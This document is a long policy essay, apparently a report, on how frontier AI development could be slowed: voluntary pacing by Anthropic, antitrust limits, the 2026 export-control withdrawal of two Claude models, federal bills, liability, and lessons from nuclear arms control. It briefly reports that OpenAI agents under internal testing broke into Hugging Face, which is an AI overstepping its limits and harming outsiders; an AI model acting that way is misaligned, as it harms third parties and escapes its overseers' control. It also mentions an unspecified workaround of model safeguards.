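A company that withholds a model from release can still use it to build the next one. Research could even speed up if the company runs experiments on chips that would otherwise have served customers. Lost revenue would eventually make it harder to buy more chips, though a company with rich investors could go a long time without that revenue.

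Unreleased models also affect estimates of how fast Anthropic is advancing. Mowshowitz notes that including the most recent ones raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. With public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once without a lasting change of pace.

### The race to the top

Amodei's main argument for voluntary action is that good practices spread. He calls this a "race to the top" and gives recruitment as an example. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done this, Amodei writes, other companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He believes customers and the media sometimes create similar pressure.

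There is some evidence that AI companies adopt safety measures after a competitor does. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's, and the accord called for outside evaluators soon after Anthropic had committed to them. But both measures were fairly easy for the companies to adopt. No other company is known to have copied Anthropic's 14-day wait, which slows a company somewhat.

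Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic tries to build the most capable models in order to have more influence on safety, which pushes its rivals to build stronger models too. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the whole field, and that a company can have some influence without leading. Mowshowitz therefore thinks the extra influence isn't worth the acceleration, especially because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate.

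It is very hard to measure whether Anthropic's influence on safety has been worth the extra speed, because nobody knows how fast OpenAI or Google would have moved without it. On speed alone, the strategy looks bad so far, since METR's estimate implies that progress at Anthropic, the company most committed to pacing, has become roughly twice as fast.

Anthropic also has new shareholders to satisfy. The company raised about $81 billion when it went public on 19 November 2026 and was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the first day, the Associated Press reported. Investors who pay that much expect rapid growth. Two months before the listing, Karpf wrote that he thought Amodei's concern was genuine but noted that he was "not worried enough to delay going public".

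Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It is also a public benefit corporation, which allows its directors to weigh its mission against profit. These protections may help it defend a modest delay, but they have not yet been tested by a decision that would make the company lose its lead.

### Competition law

Even companies that trusted each other could get into legal trouble by slowing down together. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal without weighing their benefits. For other agreements, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits to competition.

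An agreement to develop AI more slowly could look like a limit on output under antitrust law, and a safety motive might not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding and had argued that low prices would lead to dangerous construction. An earlier case concerned slower innovation: in 1969 the US government accused the big American car makers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled.

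Four consumers filed the first lawsuit over an AI slowdown within days of Amodei's essay, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, had illegally agreed to slow development. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged harm to paying subscribers. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the plaintiffs built their case on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one.

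The plaintiffs will have to prove there was an agreement, because competitors may legally make similar decisions independently. That requirement protects Anthropic's decision to wait 14 days. Antitrust law poses a greater risk to a conditional promise, such as "we will slow down if you do", which is the most useful kind of promise in an assurance game. If a rival accepts, the two companies may have made an illegal agreement.

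The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the title suggests, the administration suspects them of trying to protect their position. Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson also doubts their sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and argues that companies can hold safety talks without an exemption.

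A slowdown would protect the leading AI companies from competition only if it also restricted smaller developers, who would otherwise catch up. It is still reasonable to suspect the leaders of seeking that protection. A broad antitrust exemption would be risky mainly because the leaders could use it to agree on prices or exclude newcomers, which have nothing to do with safety.

The government has several narrower options. The Justice Department can review a proposed agreement and say that it does not intend to sue, but this would not stop private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses. Congress could exempt a specific agreement from antitrust law if the government supervises it. The Defense Production Act, which the government used in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic, is a partial model.

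The simplest solution is a law that sets the limit. Companies that obeyed it would not need an agreement with one another, and American courts generally protect competitors that lobby together for legislation. A law could also cover companies that refused to slow down voluntarily, and it could impose penalties, which a voluntary accord lacks.

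## Licences, bans and liability under national law

A government can impose limits that competing companies would not accept voluntarily. It can require a licence before a company trains or releases a model, ban some kinds of development, or make developers pay for the harm their models cause. The United States has no federal law written to license frontier AI, but in June 2026 it used export controls to force a company to withdraw two frontier models.

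### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about the company's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely that week. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even an Anthropic employee working in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

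Officials acted after another US company, apparently Amazon, told them about a way around the models' safeguards. They feared the workaround would let people use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

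On 26 June the Commerce Department let approved organisations and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. It dropped the restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and access returned the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the decision to extra safeguards Anthropic had added. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) says it was unclear which changes had persuaded the government.

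The order made the models unavailable for 18 days, but it probably slowed development very little. Anthropic could still train new models, and its American staff could legally keep using the two it had withdrawn. Only the ban on foreign staff could have slowed research directly, and for Mythos 5 it lasted 14 days. Even if the ban had covered every researcher and Mythos 5 had doubled their speed, Anthropic would have lost about seven days of progress. The actual loss was almost certainly smaller, because the ban covered only part of the staff and all other Claude models remained available.

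### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department regularly sends confidential "is-informed" letters, usually telling a chip company that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world. The letter cited two powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, and it is hard to see how that justifies restricting a user in Canada.

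Under US export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it. But a user of Fable 5 sends questions and receives answers without seeing the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the technology. The Commerce Department advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress is considering a bill that would let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that the department lacks that power now.

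The government's best argument is probably that foreign rivals could use their access for distillation. A similar case in the export rules counts against this argument. The rules do not treat sharing a compiled program with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, and the Commerce Department withdrew the order a week later. A legally doubtful order can evidently work for weeks if the company obeys it.

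Export law applies more clearly to employees who handle model weights directly, because giving them access probably releases the technology. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so a strict licensing rule for this work could slow development considerably. It would also encourage those researchers to work in other countries.

### The voluntary framework

Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models to cover. Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory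 testing, according to The Next Web. The final order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence for developing or releasing models.

After the Anthropic letter, companies had reason to doubt that the framework was voluntary. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, and it received clearance for a broad launch on 8 July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the threat of similar treatment left OpenAI with little real choice. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said at the time that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

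The framework, like the withdrawal, mainly affects availability. OpenAI could use GPT-5.6 in its own research during the 12 days when most customers could not.

### The federal bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several much stronger laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The table adds a fourth bill, which would go furthest.

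| Bill | What the government could do | Power to limit growth in capabilities | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | None directly | Bill from Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
| MONITOR Act | Refuse approval, which every advanced model would need before release | None directly | Bill from Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
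| SAFE AI Act | Set safety standards, place evaluators inside companies and block models | Yes, by limiting the growth itself or the inputs to development | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Enforce a ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced development | Yes, by prohibition | Bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar |

The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July with Republican support, focused on safety frameworks, audits and incident reports. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the Act's stricter duties would apply to developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A spending test would stay effective longer than a compute threshold because a company cannot escape it just by training its models more efficiently.

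The SAFE AI Act is the most relevant to speed. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could cap research compute as one of those inputs. A cap on capability growth would be harder to defend, because no scale measures capability in reliable units. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

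Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If the president signed it in June 2027, the limits on growth could not start until December 2028. If algorithmic efficiency keeps growing sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability will fall about 15-fold in those 18 months.

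Sanders and Casar's bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected in November that it would criminalise some of today's AI. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Another proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only require CAISI to track how far AI models can develop their successors. Rep. Whitesides's office presents it as a direct response to the employees' July statement.

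Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill could make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. The draft would apply only where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after the criticism.

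### Prospects after the elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Most bills need 60 of 100 Senate votes, and then either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.

Congress has been slow so far. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of these bills had reached a vote of the full House. But some Republicans do want legislation. That month, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Another Senate draft would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*),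 but none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws.

A law that requires testing and incident reports seems achievable in 2027. A binding limit on speed is much less likely while Trump is president, unless a serious incident changes his mind.

### Controlling release and controlling development

Requiring a licence to release a model would do little to slow development, even if the requirement were strict, because it applies only after a company has trained the model. The company may have been using the model internally for months by then, and it can carry on its research with the model if the government refuses the licence.

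Amodei's proposals have moved towards controlling development. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared AI models to aircraft and said the government should be able to block deployment because of four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. By November he was also proposing speed limits and embedded evaluators.

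To limit development, a regulator would need to know about models before their release. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before companies used them internally. This would work only if companies could not hide models, so evaluators would also need an inventory of chips, records of training runs and logs of what AI models were doing inside each company. They would need the power to question staff under legal protection, inspect data centres without the company's permission and order a training run to stop. Anthropic has voluntarily given METR some of this access.

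OpenAI was testing the agents internally when they broke into Hugging Face, which shows why internal use matters. LawAI, a legal research organisation, responded to recent incidents by calling for compulsory reporting, powers to investigate serious cases, and more visibility into how companies use models internally.

### Could the United States act now?

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require companies to pace development with "essentially no further preparation". The simplest order would make companies use all their compute to serve customers, which would in effect pause development. Whistleblowers might be enough to enforce it if the penalties were harsh, though the project would prefer auditors with extensive access. It acknowledges that some of its proposals may need an act of Congress.

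Staffing need not be a major obstacle if companies cooperate. METR studied Anthropic's pace, with the company's cooperation, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, so similar teams at five companies would need about 13. A regulator facing a company that wanted to hide something would need more people and better technical tools. The government has also done little to prepare. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, complained in June that there had been "no hiring of experts" and called the approval process "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS.

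Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. These auditors could help check compliance with a limit on research compute if the government set one.

The law is a more serious obstacle. Export controls restrict transfers to foreigners, so they generally cannot stop an American company from training a model at home. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory licensing scheme that lacked a plausible basis in statute. A president could try using the Defense Production Act, which gives the government some control over industry for national defence, but companies would probably argue that Congress never meant it to stop research. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws, so judges are now freer to reject the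 government's interpretation.

The AI Futures Project is therefore probably right about a short pause, especially if companies chose to comply, as Anthropic did in June. Its argument is less convincing for a pause that companies fought in court for a year. In either case, the main obstacle is political. When Trump abandoned the first version of his executive order in May, he said he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", as quoted in Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026).

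### Liability as a brake

Liability works without a regulator having to choose the right speed. If developers must pay for the harm their models cause, they have a reason to slow down whenever that would prevent enough harm. Suppose a delay costs a company C and lowers the probability of a disaster from p₁ to p₂. The disaster would cause harm H, and the company could pay at most A. If courts always made it pay as much as it could, a company that cared only about money would delay when

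(p₁ − p₂) × min(H, A) > C

Suppose, using invented numbers, that three months of extra safety work costs $5 billion and lowers the chance of a $2 trillion disaster from 2% to 1%. A company that could pay the full damages would wait, because the work would reduce its expected bill by $20 billion. If the company could pay only $200 billion, the reduction would be just $2 billion, less than the work costs, so it would carry on without the delay.

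Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It affects even very valuable companies, because their shares would lose much of their value after a disaster and shareholders are not personally liable for damages the company cannot pay. The incentive is also weaker when victims might lose in court. If they had only a one in five chance of winning, even the company that could pay in full would save an average of $4 billion by delaying, which is less than the delay would cost. If a disaster disabled the courts, victims could not collect damages at all.

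The type of liability also affects speed. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care does not pay for accidents that still happen, so it has little reason to build fewer or less powerful models. Under strict liability, it pays even if it was careful, which makes the risky activity more expensive. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Another Senate bill, from 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let individuals and attorneys general sue, according to Faegre Drinker's *California's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025).

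Compulsory insurance would help with smaller disasters, since insurers could charge more for dangerous practices. For harms too large to insure, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages in cases where a model caused limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe. The company would then pay for the risk before a catastrophe happened, since afterwards it might not have enough money to cover the damages.

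Lawsuits over frontier development have been rare because, as LawAI notes, they usually follow only very serious harm. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The case may test how far existing law reaches. Because the attack happened during an evaluation, a win for California could make companies more careful about testing and internal use, which release licences don't cover. It would probably slow development only if companies had to delay their models to meet the required standard of care.

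### Cooperation and the risk of abuse

The Trump administration argues that American companies lead because the government refused to burden them with regulation. Its executive order presents cooperation as the way to deploy secure technology quickly, including tools that defend hospitals, banks and utilities against hackers. The case for cooperation has some merit, because companies know far more about their models than officials do and can share that information sooner under a voluntary scheme. But cooperation is a poor way to limit speed, because the companies that gain most from going faster can refuse to take part.

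The administration's interventions show the danger of letting officials decide without clear rules. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and had labelled it a "supply chain risk", so some observers suspected that the export order was another punishment. The Center for American Progress concedes that the order may have been legitimate, but points out that under secret rules a president could give one party early access to a powerful model before an election, or block a company while approving a rival in which his family had invested.

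Amodei wants protection against political favouritism. The Center for American Progress would require public disclosure and court review, and might also let Congress overrule the president. The AI Futures Project notes that a uniform limit on compute would be harder to use against a particular company than a system in which officials judge each model's risk.

### The European Union and China

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about a model, evaluate it, and order its provider to restrict it or withdraw it from the EU market, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. But the Act applies mainly to models offered in Europe, so an American company could withdraw its model there and keep developing it in California. The Netherlands could do more to slow development by stopping ASML from exporting EUV machines. This would eventually slow the growth of chip supply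 everywhere, but factories would keep running the machines they already have.

The James Madison Institute notes that China's government can veto AI products offered to its public. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers of some public services to undergo a security assessment, but exempt models that companies develop and do not offer to the public. The government could presumably remove this exemption more easily than a democracy could. But Chinese developers trail the frontier by months, so slowing them would not slow the frontier.

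The United States has more power than other countries over frontier AI development because the leading developers are American. The AI Futures Project estimates that if American companies halted development, Chinese companies would need about a year to catch up. This is longer than their current lag because they would have no new American models and methods to learn from.

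## Controls on nuclear weapons

A national law can slow only the developers within a government's reach, so a lasting limit on frontier AI would probably need an agreement between rival countries. Governments have more experience with such agreements on nuclear weapons than on any other technology. Since 1939, scientists and governments have tried to limit knowledge of how to build these weapons, their testing, the number each country has, and their spread to new countries.

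### Keeping fission secret

In a nuclear chain reaction, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases energy and more neutrons. The reaction grows only if, on average, more than one of these neutrons splits another nucleus. In early 1939 nobody knew how many neutrons each split released, so nobody knew whether a bomb was possible.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, wanted to keep Germany from learning whether fission releases neutrons. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how he nearly succeeded. In February Szilard warned Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was working on the same question, that he might soon send a telegram about secrecy. Weeks passed without one, and in March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Szilard and Enrico Fermi had found the same thing at Columbia University in New York. Fermi thought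 secrecy was wrong but agreed to delay their papers.

Szilard's group then proposed that physicists in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark still send their papers to journals, to record who made each discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. The laboratories would share results privately in the meantime. Leading British physicists agreed, as did a team in Washington and, despite his doubts, Niels Bohr.

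Joliot refused because he believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to a plan that seemed to come from two refugees. If others published first, his team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He also expected privately circulated papers to reach Germany anyway. Finally, an American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington team had already announced the key result.

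In April the French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which soon began supporting research. One team's refusal was enough to end the scheme, and one AI company could spoil a voluntary slowdown in the same way.

A second attempt succeeded in June 1940, when France was close to defeat and physicists had become more willing to accept secrecy. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. The government took no part. Fermi had already reluctantly held back a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so was suitable for a reactor. German physicists later measured carbon wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Louis Turner of Princeton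 also withheld a paper that pointed towards plutonium, the easiest route to a bomb.

This secrecy probably slowed Germany, but it didn't slow the United States, because the committee still circulated sensitive papers to selected researchers. It also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped publishing on fission and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. Similarly, secrecy about AI methods probably slows the followers but not the leaders.

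### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan to stop every country from making nuclear weapons. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mining to enrichment, and would license and inspect the rest. Once this system was working, the United States would give up its bombs, then about nine. No country could use its veto in the Security Council to escape punishment for a violation.

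The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, with countries first banning and destroying all nuclear weapons and then agreeing on controls. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit foreign inspectors and abandon its own project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without any assurance that the Soviet Union was not building some. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in August 1949.

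Historians still argue about whether either side expected the other to accept. But even two sincere governments would have found it hard to agree on who should go first. An agreement to slow AI could meet the same problem if it froze the United States and China at their current positions, because China would have to accept a lasting American lead.

### Limits on testing

Designers learn from tests whether a weapon works and how to improve it, so limits on testing are the nuclear controls closest to a limit on the speed of development. The first was a voluntary pause by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with a large series of tests that it had prepared in secret, and the United States followed within weeks. The three countries carried out 116 tests in 1958 and 177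 in 1962, the highest total of any year. This is a clear case of rebound. Weapons laboratories had continued their design work during the pause and had many ideas to test when it ended.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. Distant instruments could detect explosions in the open, but some underground tests looked like earthquakes. The United States wanted seven inspections a year to investigate doubtful cases, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three.

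Published counts of nuclear tests differ slightly, but they all show the same shift underground:

| Location of tests | 1945–1963 | 1964 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere, space or under water | About 460 | About 70 |
| Underground | About 140 | About 1,390 |

After the treaty, only France and China, which had not signed it, tested above ground. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but testing rose from about 32 tests a year before it to about 44 a year between 1964 and 1996. *30 years later* (Hall, 2026) notes that the nuclear states used underground tests to continue developing new weapons.

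In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. To check compliance, each side estimated the power of the other's explosions from the seismic waves they produced. The relationship depends on the rock beneath the test site. If *m* is the seismic magnitude and *Y* the power in kilotons, approximate formulas for the two main sites are:

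Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

A 150-kiloton explosion would therefore measure about magnitude 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 in Kazakhstan, where the rock carries seismic waves better. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a legal Soviet test of that size would estimate its power at more than 450 kilotons. American analysts knew about this difference but disagreed about how much to correct for it.

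The treaty stalled in the Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. In 1988 each country let the other measure an explosion at its test site. Scientists lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb and recorded how quickly the shock wave crushed the cable, which gave a more direct estimate of the explosion's power. The treaty took effect in 1990, 16 years after the two countries signed it. It limited the size of each test but not the number of tests, and designers could still test parts of larger weapons at reduced power.

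The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It is not in force because it requires ratification by 44 named countries and lacks it from nine, including the United States, China and Russia. Yet 188 countries have signed it, and North Korea is the only country to have openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. A network of about 300 stations monitors for explosions and samples the air for radioactive particles. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the network detected all six North Korean tests.

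Very small explosions are harder to identify, and the treaty's organisation can't demand an inspection until the treaty is in force. This year the United States accused China of a small test in June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) describes the seismic evidence as inconclusive. According to Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), President Trump has threatened to resume American testing, and China and Russia deny his accusations.

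Of these agreements, the 1996 ban has probably done the most to slow weapons development, because designers cannot fully trust a very new type of weapon without testing it. But the ban cannot reliably prevent a country from building its first bomb, since the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without testing the design. Countries with long experience of testing can also maintain and modify their weapons using computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a chain reaction.

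### Slowing the spread

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. By the end of the 1970s, six or seven countries had them, depending on whether one counts India, which had tested a device in 1974. Nine countries have them today. South Africa built a few weapons and later dismantled them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, deserves some of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. It let the five countries that had already tested them keep them in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. Other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology. It is hard to say how much the treaty achieved by itself. Kennedy's warning was partly about which countries could build a bomb, and many of them had little wish to. The United States also protected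 its allies and pressed some, including South Korea, to abandon weapons programmes.

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept "safeguards", the checks carried out by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency concentrates on uranium and plutonium because obtaining material pure enough for a weapon is harder than designing one. Countries report how much they hold and where, and inspectors check each plant's figures. The stock at the start of a period, plus what arrived, minus what left, should equal the stock at the end.

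The agency tries to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", its estimate of the amount needed for one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Some critics think a bomb might need only a half to an eighth as much. The agency also tries to detect a loss before a country could turn the material into a weapon, so it normally inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material.

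Inspectors can detect missing material without measuring every container precisely. A quick check of every container can reveal a large loss from one. To catch small losses from many containers, inspectors measure a random sample more carefully. Suppose a country takes one kilogram of plutonium from each of eight containers in a store of 100. If inspectors test *n* containers, the chance that they miss all eight is approximately (1 − *n*/100)⁸. Testing 25 reduces this to about 10%, which meets the agency's target of at least a 90% chance of detection for the most sensitive material.

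The method works less well at very large plants. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it with an error of 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras and checks of the building's layout. The IAEA budgeted about $150 million for all its verification work in 2022, 0.3% of what Nvidia's chief executive says a gigawatt of AI capacity can cost.

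### How countries got around safeguards

Baker finds no case of a country trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under these safeguards. Countries that wanted a bomb built secret plants instead. Iraq came close to making a bomb before the 1991 Gulf War, partly in buildings next to those inspectors were visiting. Libya, Syria and Iran also built secret facilities that the standard safeguards missed.

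The original safeguards could not reliably find secret nuclear plants, and their designers had not expected them to. Some negotiators had assumed that intelligence agencies would discover such plants, or that most countries could not build them. Others thought that governments would never accept more intrusive inspections. After the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program, the International Atomic Energy Agency drew up an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit many more places at short notice and take samples to look for traces of nuclear material. Members must accept the protocol separately, and many have not.

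North Korea built a nuclear bomb even though inspectors had detected its cheating. In 1992 they found that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze its plutonium production for about eight years but secretly worked on enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb. The agreement collapsed in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty sets no penalty for violations. The IAEA can report a country to the UN Security Council, but governments then have to decide what to do.

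The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is the closest nuclear precedent for a limit on speed. It restricted how many centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and how much enriched uranium Iran could keep. American officials estimated that this increased the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. Other governments would therefore have had more time to react if Iran broke the deal. The United States withdrew in 2018, Iran expanded its enrichment, and by 2022 American officials estimated that it would need only a few weeks.

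### Limits on arsenals

The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop the existing nuclear powers from building more weapons. The world's total stock grew from under 40,000 when the treaty opened to about 70,000 in 1986. The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) made separate agreements to limit their own arsenals, of which these were the most important:

| Agreement | Main limit | How the countries checked compliance |
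|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Freeze on the number of long-range missile launchers | Satellites and other remote monitoring |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ban on ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Satellites and inspections |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers each | Satellites, inspections and missile test data |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each | Satellites, inspections and exchanges of data |

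SALT I limited launchers but not the warheads each missile carried, so both countries fitted missiles with several warheads each. The United States, for example, installed 550 Minuteman III missiles, which could carry three warheads each, or 1,650 in total. A compute threshold has a similar weakness, because a developer can get more capability from the same amount of training compute.

Later treaties counted warheads and required reductions. The world now has about 12,000 nuclear weapons. The treaties contributed to the decline by giving each side better evidence that the other was also reducing, but the Cold War had also ended and neither side wanted to keep paying for so many weapons.

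Critics doubt that governments enforce these agreements. NIPP (2026), a hawkish American think tank, argues that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The INF Treaty gives this argument some support. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile but did not withdraw until 2019. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring had been adequate, which suggests that the delay had more to do with deciding how to respond than with detecting the violation.

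New START expired on 5 February 2026, which left no treaty limit on the US and Russian arsenals, the world's two largest. Its inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that Trump declined Putin's offer to keep respecting the treaty's main limits. His administration wants a broader agreement that includes China. In September a Kremlin spokesman said that talks should already have begun (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). Trump, Putin and Xi held their first three-way discussion of nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November, but they agreed only to hold a dialogue on reducing risks.

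### When inspections threaten security

If an arms race costs both sides money and leaves neither safer, they should both prefer an agreement. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that they seldom reach one because each side fears the other will cheat, and inspectors who can see enough to detect cheating may also learn how to attack the country they are inspecting.

An agreement must therefore give inspectors enough access to make cheating risky, but not so much that the other side gains a dangerous advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors must see 70% of a country's military sites to detect cheating reliably, but that showing more than 50% would leave the country open to attack. No level of inspection would then satisfy both sides, even if both intended to comply.

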